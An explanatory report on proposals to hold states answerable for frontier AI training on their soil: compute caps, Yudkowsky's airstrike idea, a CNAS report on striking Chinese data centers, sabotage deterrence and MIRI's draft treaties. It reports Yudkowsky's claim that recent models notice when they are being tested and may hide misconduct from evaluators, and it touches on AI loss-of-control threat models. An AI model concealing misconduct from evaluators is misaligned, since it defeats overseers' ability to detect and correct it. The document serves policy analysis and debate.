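# Proposals to Hold Host States Answerable for Unauthorized Frontier AI Training

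## What does it mean to hold a state answerable for AI training?

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed ways to hold a state answerable when anyone, including a private company, develops dangerous AI on its territory. The host state is the one where an AI project's chips, data center or developer is located. Some proponents want treaties that oblige the host state to stop the developer. Others rely on cutting off the state's chips and trade, and a few accept destroying the data center by sabotage or air strike. No such arrangement is in force.

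Most of the proposals are concerned with the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the leading companies are openly trying to build ASI, that no foreseeable technique would keep it under human control, and that governments should therefore prohibit its development by international agreement. Many researchers dispute some part of this argument, but most of the proposals start from something like it.

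### Training runs, chips and data centers

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. Computers take a stretch of text, predict the next fragment (a "token"), measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model further by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success with a numerical score. Frontier AI training is all the computation that produces or substantially improves the most capable general-purpose models.

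Engineers do not write an AI system's abilities line by line, and Miotti stresses that even the developers understand little of what happens inside the finished system. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a blueprint whether the system is safe, but can count the computation used to train it. Many proposals for limits start from that count.

The unit of the count is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on numbers with fractional parts. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token: two for the prediction and four for working out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would thus need

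6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Policy writers often use Nvidia's H100 as the reference chip, and one draft treaty defines an "H100-equivalent" as 990 trillion FLOP per second. Chips in a real run are slower because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of that speed, 20,000 of them would finish the run above in about 53 days, and 5,000 would take about seven months. Both runs use the same total FLOP, so a limit on total FLOP catches a slow run in a modest building as well as a fast one in a large building, while a limit on the number of chips in one place catches only the fast one. Both kinds of limit become less meaningful over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of each operation.

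A large data center is a building or campus that houses the chips and their networking, cooling and power supply. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and the equipment around it can roughly double that, so 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts. The biggest sites need far more, and Miotti compares their consumption to that of small cities. He also notes that these sites depend on very few suppliers, since Nvidia designs most of the most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them.

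### Why the proposals address governments

The state where the training hardware is located holds most of the practical controls over it. Its officials grant or refuse the building permit and the grid connection, and its customs service sees the chips arrive. If the operator ignores an order to stop, the state's police can enter and switch the machines off. A foreign government can do none of this without the host's consent, short of a covert operation or an attack.

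Countries could instead regulate the companies directly. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked every country to adopt licensing, liability for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, and exclusion from the market for companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such laws work where a government wants to enforce them, but they do much less about a company based in a country whose government is content to have it there. Host-state proposals try to cover this case, and they also have to cover governments that run the project themselves.

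The host state can be hard to identify, though. The developer may have its headquarters in one country, rent a data center in a second and depend on chips from a third. Pressure can then fall on the country with the data center, as it did under a US rule of November 2026. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centers, not to prevent dangerous training, but it placed a new control on five countries' imports because of who might rent computers there.

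### Four senses of "answerable"

Suppose a private firm installs 100,000 advanced chips in a data center in a small country and begins a training run that other governments consider intolerable. The host country's ministers know about the run but do nothing because they like the tax revenue.

If the host state has a duty to prevent unauthorized training runs, it is already in breach, whether or not the model ever hurts anyone. The duty might come from a treaty or from the general principle of due diligence, under which a state must take reasonable measures to keep activities on its territory from harming other states. Because the duty concerns the host's own conduct, a government that had inspected the site, ordered a halt and sent the police might have met it even if the firm evaded those measures.

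A duty to repair arises later, once there is damage. Suppose the finished model breaks into hospital networks in a neighboring country. To claim compensation from the host state, the neighbor must show what caused the damage and why the host, and not only the firm, should pay. In law, attribution is the rule that decides when an act counts as the act of a state. A duty to repair makes sense for harm of this size, but it offers very little against human extinction, the outcome that Miotti and others fear most, because no claimant or court would remain.

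Other governments can put economic pressure on the host in the example without finding it at fault, even if it has broken no promise. They can refuse to sell it more chips, cut its banks off from payments or raise tariffs on its exports until the run stops. Miotti lists export controls and sanctions among the tools that members of his proposed agreement could use against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

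In the last sense, a state is answerable because it is exposed to sabotage or force. A rival could corrupt the training software through a cyberattack or destroy the data center with missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the best-known statement of this idea. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), the paper claims that a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke its rivals to sabotage, including attacks on data centers.

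If the firm had instead told the host that it was renting out ordinary cloud computing, and the host's inspectors had believed it after reasonable checks, the host would probably have met its duty to prevent, and a claim for repair would be harder to make. Sanctions might end quickly once the ministers learned the truth and closed the site. But while the chips were running, a rival that feared the result would have the same reason to attack as before. Sabotage and force depend much more on where the hardware is than on whether the host is at fault. A proposal can combine several of the four senses, for instance by imposing a duty in a treaty and permitting force against those who break it, and a critic may accept the duty but reject the force.

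### Unauthorized by whose rule?

Training is "unauthorized" only if it breaks a rule. The rule may be a limit in an international agreement, which the member states have consented to and can use to assess a run against an agreed figure. Or it may be only a declaration by other states that they will not tolerate certain runs. A host may know of such a declaration without having accepted it, and the state that made it also judges whether a run violates it. In December 2026 no binding international limit on training existed, so a run of any size could be unauthorized only under such a declaration.

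If a company breaks its own country's law by training a model, the government may prosecute it. That violation does not make the government answerable to other governments unless it has promised them that it would maintain and enforce such a law.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The most prominent commitment of the autumn came from companies. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not ASI.) The one-page text is legally unenforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. The passages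 reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commit companies to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", but they set no cap on training and leave legislation as a possibility for later.

The main development between governments was a channel for talks between the US and China, which does not oblige either state to stop a training run within its borders. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a bilateral line for reporting incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which use nearly the same words apart from the name of the technology. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides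 would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination so that AI always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders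 agree on human control of military SI* reports finding no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other governments have used stronger language. In September, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. That same week, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it in place by next year, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. French President Emmanuel Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had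 signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and he argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*; this would be a form of economic pressure.

Support for an actual prohibition comes mostly from individual legislators. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked Andy Burnham to back a bill by Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has drafted a bill that would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that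 he intends to revive the bill in January, but it would be only a domestic law if it passed.

None of the governments in these accounts has endorsed a binding international limit on training. A joint statement that a group of heads of state issued in late September, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", makes this somewhat less certain. The Future of Life Institute responded on 28 September by urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. That response would be odd if the signatories had already committed to binding limits, but it does not settle what they endorsed. The closest thing to a legal limit is the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Developers who train models with more compute than that normally owe extra safety duties, but the Act does not prohibit the training.

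### The harboring precedent

American policy after 11 September 2001 is the obvious comparison for a government being punished for what a private group did from its territory. President George W. Bush announced that evening that the United States would treat states that harbored terrorists like the terrorists themselves. Al-Qaeda had planned the attacks from its base in Afghanistan. The Taliban government there had sheltered the group and refused to surrender its leaders, and in October the United States went to war against it. A state that tolerates a dangerous AI project on its territory would be in a similar position, except that al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people, whereas a training run is ordinary commercial activity whose harm is a forecast. Miotti takes his models from nuclear deterrence and non-proliferation and does not mention the harboring doctrine. Mutual Assured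 AI Malfunction (MAIM), the sabotage regime in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also borrows its name from nuclear deterrence. It is not established that the other authors rely on the doctrine either, so the likeness is best treated as an analogy and not as part of their case.

### The proposals in order of date

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. That August, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, with trade restrictions for those that fail. In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* set out MAIM, under which rivals threaten to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Late in 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty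 that would require its parties to prevent large training runs and would allow "Protective Actions", up to military force, against prohibited development elsewhere. Miotti's June 2026 essay also proposes an international prohibition, and it names export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as the responses to outsiders.

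## Who has proposed destroying data centers by force, and what did critics say?

Two writers account for most of the public argument about bombing data centers. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the idea in *Time* in March 2023 as a way to enforce a worldwide halt on large training runs. In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed strikes on Chinese data centers. He was considering how to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level on a wide range of tasks. Press coverage has linked the two, but they differ on whether a host state can avoid attack by obeying a rule that the attackers also obey.

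### The *Time* article

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also thought engineers would get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

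He therefore asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt. Governments would shut down all large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), stop all large training runs and track every GPU sold. Militaries and governments would not be exempt. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on biology and without text from the internet, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

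Governments would also put a ceiling on the computation anyone could use to train a model, and lower it over the years as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky gave no figures, but an invented example shows how such a ceiling would behave. Suppose it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. To keep the permitted level of ability roughly constant, the ceiling after three years has to be

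10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

With H100 chips working at 40 percent of their peak speed, a training run at the first ceiling takes about 8,100 chips and 36 days. A run at the later ceiling takes 300 chips for the same time, and they need only about half a megawatt, which a small commercial building can supply. The larger site is much easier for a bomber to find and destroy, so air strikes would become less useful for enforcement as the ceiling came down.

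The article became notorious for its passage on countries outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed such a country was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Because building the cluster is the trigger, the attack could come before any training had begun. He also wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange. He did not specify who would assess the intelligence or order the strike.

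### What Yudkowsky clarified

Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant conventional weapons, that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country under attack. He gave an example in which Britain, the United States and China believe that large training runs might kill their own populations, and Russia starts to build a large GPU cluster. He argued that the allies should destroy the cluster even if Russia were certain to respond with nuclear weapons, and that they should announce their intention well in advance so that Russia would not expect them to back down.

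He did not expect any of this to happen. He wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country had to join voluntarily, and that even a coalition willing to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He mentioned the air strike explicitly because he thinks people who propose laws and treaties should admit that these are backed by force.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he distinguished force that people can predict and avoid, as they can avoid prison by paying their taxes, from violence that comes from unknown sources and follows no known rule. He wants an international ban enforced by the first kind of force. The expensive chips needed to train and run large AI models would be kept in a limited number of data centers and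 operate only under international supervision.

In his new example, North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. Diplomats first tell its government that it is terrifying both the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless it shuts down. The strike follows only if diplomacy fails. The 2023 article described no warning between the intelligence and the air strike, so the later version makes the host's chance to comply much clearer.

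Yudkowsky also complained that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never used. Readers who know only that phrase will misunderstand him, because it omits the ban, the warning and the fact that states would carry out the strikes. But it describes the final act fairly enough, since an air strike on a data center is a bombing.

### War on states that never agreed

Critics quickly pointed out that the proposal goes beyond enforcing a treaty, since a country that never signed breaks no promise by building a data center. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only their signatories. He defended the proposal as necessary, arguing that a ban has to hold everywhere because a superintelligence built in Iceland, if data centers were legal only there, could still kill people on every continent.

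He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent, arguing that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The precedent is weaker than it looks, partly because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international safeguards on the reactor, while Israel had not joined the treaty. Historians also disagree about whether the strike slowed Iraq down, since Saddam Hussein's government afterwards put more effort into a secret program to enrich uranium. A government that lost a visible data center might likewise spread its remaining chips over smaller, hidden sites. Defenders of the article also cited Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and pointed out that neither attack led to open war. However, neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

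The comparison with tax law only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. A country that knows the rule can avoid a strike by closing the cluster, much as a taxpayer can avoid prison by paying. But taxpayers can usually vote and go to court, whereas a state outside the agreement has no say in the rule and no judge to hear its case. Predictability also requires a published threshold, which the 2023 article lacked. One reader of the 2026 essay also objected that states often use force capriciously, so force is not predictable just because a state uses it.

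Some defenders expected that the bombers would rarely fly. If the major powers had all accepted a ban, a small country would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions first. That seems right for a small country that depends on trade with them. It is much less convincing for Russia, and it offers nothing if the state outside the agreement is the United States or China, because without both of them there would be no coalition capable of making the threat. (Whether a treaty could authorize such force, and whether international law would permit it, are separate questions.)

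### The nuclear risk

A simple inequality shows what the disagreement over nuclear war depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a cluster leads to human extinction if nobody attacks it, and *s* the share of that risk that a strike would remove. Let *n* be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *h* the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. The strike reduces expected harm only if

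*p* × *s* > *n* × *h*.

The following examples use illustrative guesses of *s* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3. If a strike on North Korea carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, *p* would have to exceed 3 percent. In the Russian example retaliation is certain, so *n* = 1, and *p* would have to exceed 60 percent. Yudkowsky is close to certain of extinction, so he can accept both strikes. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent might accept the first but would have to reject the second. One early critic, who put the danger from AI below 20 percent, called it insane to risk a global nuclear war by bombing Chinese data centers. The arithmetic supports that critic if *n* is high.

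The probability *p* also applies to one particular cluster, and may be far lower than the chance that AI as a whole ends in disaster. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wants the limit drawn conservatively because nobody knows where the danger begins, so most clusters just above it would be fairly harmless in themselves. But he argues that if a nuclear threat could protect one forbidden data center, it would wreck the arrangement that protects everyone, so the strike is also meant to deter the next country. The history of nuclear weapons is mixed evidence for that. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, yet most other countries kept observing the treaty. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the world can survive another nuclear power but not a superintelligence.

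Yudkowsky relies heavily on clear warnings to keep *n* small. He writes that wars often begin because one side fails to predict the other's response, and he mentions the views that Hitler misread British warnings over Poland and that Saddam Hussein misread diplomatic signals before invading Kuwait. Clear warnings prevent that sort of war, but they do much less when a government understands the threat and refuses anyway, perhaps because it thinks the talk of extinction is a pretext for keeping it weak. Yudkowsky treats nuclear retaliation by North Korea as unlikely but possible, and would go ahead regardless.

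### How certain is extinction?

The whole case depends on how large *p* is, and nobody has measured it. Yudkowsky argues that developers grow AI systems without designing their inner workings, that people can discover some of the problems in controlling something much smarter than humans only by trial and error, and that the first serious error would leave no chance to try again. He adds that recent models usually notice when someone is testing them and may try to hide misconduct from the evaluator. These are reasons to take the danger seriously, but they do not show that the probability is close to one, because they leave open whether methods that work on weaker systems could keep working, or whether progress might be slow enough to allow some practice.

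He also cites a statement by several hundred academics, Nobel laureates and others that the risk of extinction from AI deserves to be taken as seriously as nuclear war. He claims only that this much agreement is enough to motivate policy. A person can sign such a statement and support an international ban but still think it wrong to risk a nuclear exchange over one data center.

Critics who share much of Yudkowsky's worry argue that someone who knows his estimate is far from that of most experts should hesitate before urging extreme action based on it, even if he has gone over his reasoning many times. In his essay, Yudkowsky answers a cruder argument, that extinction cannot be a real danger because belief in it might lead people to violence. He is right that this is a fallacy, but his answer does not address the point about expert disagreement. A better reply would be that the air strikes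 he proposes require a coalition of major powers that already accepts the danger, and their governments would have heard from the other experts before joining. But that reply does not address the people who would be bombed, whose government may have heard the same experts and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Private violence

After the attack on Altman's house, some opponents argued that anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction must logically favor violence against the people who build it. Yudkowsky rejects violence by private individuals, and in the April 2026 essay he argues mainly that it would not work. He says that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips Nvidia would have sold it. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, in his view,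 because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He adds that attacks make the public and politicians less sympathetic to a movement, and cites statistics that nonviolent movements succeed more often.

Yudkowsky chose this argument because it should convince even a reader with no moral scruples, but a outcome that comes only "slightly later" could still appeal to someone who wants to gain time. One sympathetic commenter thought that the attacker probably saw Altman as part of what drives the race and hoped to gain time by removing him. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also needs the claim that violence backfires, which commenters disputed. One argued that movements that won through violence tend to hide or excuse it afterwards, which would distort the statistics. Another had reviewed the research on protests and concluded that violent ones probably do not work, but was unsure whether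 they make things worse.

Yudkowsky's text does not support the charge of incitement. Both the article and the essay ask governments to act, and one man's attack on one company would leave every other data center running. Talk of extinction could still make an unstable reader more likely to attack someone, but a single firebombing cannot show whether it does.

### Stokes and the race with China

Stokes's CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, appeared on 27 August 2026, about a week before most of the headlines. He assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers five ways it could shift power between the United States and China. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which is close to Yudkowsky's fear. The other four are economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political after-effects, where the danger to the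 United States is that China gets ahead.

None of the report's nine closing recommendations to American policymakers is to bomb China. The closest is that officials should rehearse a crisis in which China approaches AGI, to work out when and how Washington could intervene. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The report discusses force earlier, in passages that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes. There, Stokes considers sabotaging the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes attacking with missiles and bombs as "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

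The report lists strikes as the riskiest option and does not recommend carrying them out, but Stokes does propose planning for them. He wants the government to examine whether strikes would be feasible, including preventive ones before China has AGI. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense should start working out what intelligence would justify measures of this kind. Such planning can make strikes easier to order later.

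His own analysis gives reasons for caution. According to CNAS, AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might prove unworkable. The arrival of AGI might also be gradual and impossible to observe. A president who ordered a strike would then accept a serious and immediate risk of war to prevent an advantage that might never come, without knowing how close China was to AGI.

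For a host state, this threat is very different from Yudkowsky's. Under his ban, China would give up frontier AI training along with everyone else, and its leaders could see the Americans doing the same. In the situation Stokes describes, the United States continues its own projects, and China can avoid the danger only by staying behind. A Chinese government that feared superintelligence as much as Yudkowsky does would have a reason to accept his ban, but even a very cautious one would have little reason to accept permanent second place. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. Other countries can fear falling behind just as Americans do, and the proposal for mutual sabotage starts from that symmetry.

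### How people read the report

Headlines varied in accuracy. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider", but TechRadar presented the riskiest option on Stokes's list as an instruction to bomb. TechRadar's article also claims that he treats AGI as inevitable, though the report makes no forecast. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, calls the strikes a recommendation and says it has been widely criticized as reckless. A language model wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view.

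William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, criticized the idea itself. He said that attacking data centers because of what someone might do with them in the future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His objection applies whether Stokes recommended strikes or only wanted them studied, because any preventive strike rests on a prediction.

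The Chinese reaction was harsher. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, appeared only weeks before Trump and Xi were due to hold talks on AI in Washington. It compared talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that the global digital order would collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labeled a strategic threat. It also stressed CNAS's closeness to official Washington, noting that its founders include Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, where Stokes also worked. A state newspaper has its own reasons to make an American think tank look official, and the editorial cites no sign that the Trump administration had adopted the idea. Still, it shows how readily such a report can be taken in Beijing as evidence of hostile intent.

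### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

By then armed forces had attacked several data centers. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iranian state media claimed another attack on 2 April, on an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to an article published by Georgia Tech. The same article describes a missile strike on 11 March against a Tehran data center belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank, and tentatively attributes it to American or Israeli forces. This data center was probably the one that The Washington Times (2026) describes as processing banking transactions, which unnamed sources called the main means of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

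These attacks show that data centers are vulnerable. They are large, fixed buildings that depend on outside power and cooling equipment, and the Gulf sites were within range of a country at war with the owners' government. It is harder to tell how much an attacker gains by hitting one. TechRadar claims that the strikes on Amazon knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline, but it doesn't name any system or say how long the outage lasted. The length of a cloud outage also wouldn't translate directly into a delay for a training run. A cloud company restores service partly by moving customers' work to other sites, and a developer could do the same with a half-trained model only if it had enough spare chips elsewhere.

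The example from the first section, a model with 400 billion parameters in training for 53 days on 20,000 H100s, shows roughly how long a strike would delay a run. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the data needed to resume. At a typical 14 or so bytes per parameter, the checkpoint would be about 5.6 terabytes, and an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 75 minutes. If missiles destroy the whole building on day 40, but the developer has a recent checkpoint elsewhere and access to 5,000 similar chips, the last 13 days of work take 52 days, so the attack delays the run by less than six weeks. If the developer has no other chips and cannot buy any, the project stops. A strike is therefore most effective against a state that is already short of chips.

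The war also changed how governments and companies viewed the choice of host country. Researchers at Brookings, another Washington think tank, argued in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) that where to build these data centers is now a strategic decision as well as a commercial one. They want governments to decide which equipment and computing work may go to which countries, and on what conditions, before today's investments become too costly to reverse. Countries that are easy to attack could lose business under such rules even if they had supervised every training run perfectly.

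These attacks do not show whether the threat of force can deter frontier AI training. Iran did not demand that the Emirates or Bahrain stop a training run before it attacked, so neither host had a chance to comply. The attacks also came during an existing conflict, whereas a strike to enforce a limit on training would probably come in peacetime and might start a war. And the attackers' interest in the sites seems to have had little to do with frontier models, since the Bank Sepah center, for example, handled payments.

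The closest thing to deterrence was a threat against Stargate, a large AI data center in the Emirates. According to The Washington Times, Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly threatened to hit it if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. The threat was meant to influence the United States, so the Emirates could not have removed it by limiting what anyone trained at the data center.

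## What would the draft treaties oblige a host state to do?

Iran's threat against Stargate included no rule about training that the Emirates could have complied with. Several drafters have tried to write such a rule. In 2023 Andrea Miotti helped draft a treaty based on a global cap on computing. Its members would prohibit both civilians and armed forces from developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety regulations. Members would also report their own large concentrations of chips and practice halting a dangerous run, but they would leave the design of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

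The cap would have immediately made some existing products illegal. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and MIRI's *Summary* of its own later proposal lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

MIRI researchers used the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in two much longer texts, but only to limit new training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a closely related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The September drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and both groups call their numbers guesses. The host's duties are nearly the same in the two texts, but the November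 agreement gives the United States and China far more control over how those duties work.

### A promise that covers private firms

Each member would promise to "prohibit and prevent" the development of ASI within its borders and jurisdiction. Both texts define ASI as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could show that a half-trained model was going to reach that level, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build ASI, whatever they say they are building.

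The same promise makes the host answerable for private companies. In the first section's example, a small country's ministers tolerated a private firm's run. Because the government had agreed "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct a run above the limit, another member would need to show only that the run exceeded the limit and took place in the country. It would not need to prove that the ministers ordered the run, paid for it or directed the firm.

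The host's liability is less clear if the firm had deceived the ministers. If "prevent" is read literally, every illegal run is a breach by the host, however carefully its officials looked. "Not permit" suggests that the host is in breach only if it knew about the run, or at least should have known. Some other provisions support this more lenient reading. A member that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it, which would be an odd requirement if the discovery already proved that the member was in breach. For loose chips below the cluster limit, members owe only "reasonable efforts" at monitoring. Negotiators would have to settle this, since otherwise a host that was deceived could face the same penalties as one that helped.

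Scher and colleagues also considered projects that cross borders, such as a company in one country hiring an employee in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. The ban on assisting prohibited research lists funding, hosting, supervising and several other activities separately, so each of the three states has to stop the part that happens on its own territory, regardless of what the other two do.

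This goes further than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose nuclear-armed members promise not to give the weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Parties to MIRI's draft would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against ASI projects in countries outside the treaty. MIRI justifies the stronger duty by arguing that the world has survived several failures of the NPT but could not survive one ASI.

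### Limits on training

Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, including their own governments' runs. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens of text takes 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section takes 36 times the limit. Some models that already existed when MIRI wrote also exceeded it. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and one reader remarked that no regulator had dared to set one so low. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends this caution by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs.

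Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model built before the treaty counts as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had put the parameters online for anyone to download. Governments could not recall those files, but they could stop companies on their territory from substantially improving the models.

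The host would have to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, but the drafts differ on how runs are approved. Under the September treaty, the host sends a new international agency the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. Under the November agreement, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list.

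Suppose a French hospital group wants to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of medical text, which takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. The November agreement would require the group to get permission from the United States and China. The agreement's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considers safe, but either country could veto an exemption. Neither text would require approval for runs below 10²² FLOP.

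### Why sixteen chips?

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared, monitored site, because large hidden stocks of chips would make a ceiling on FLOP hard to enforce. Each member would also have to register the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would still count until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

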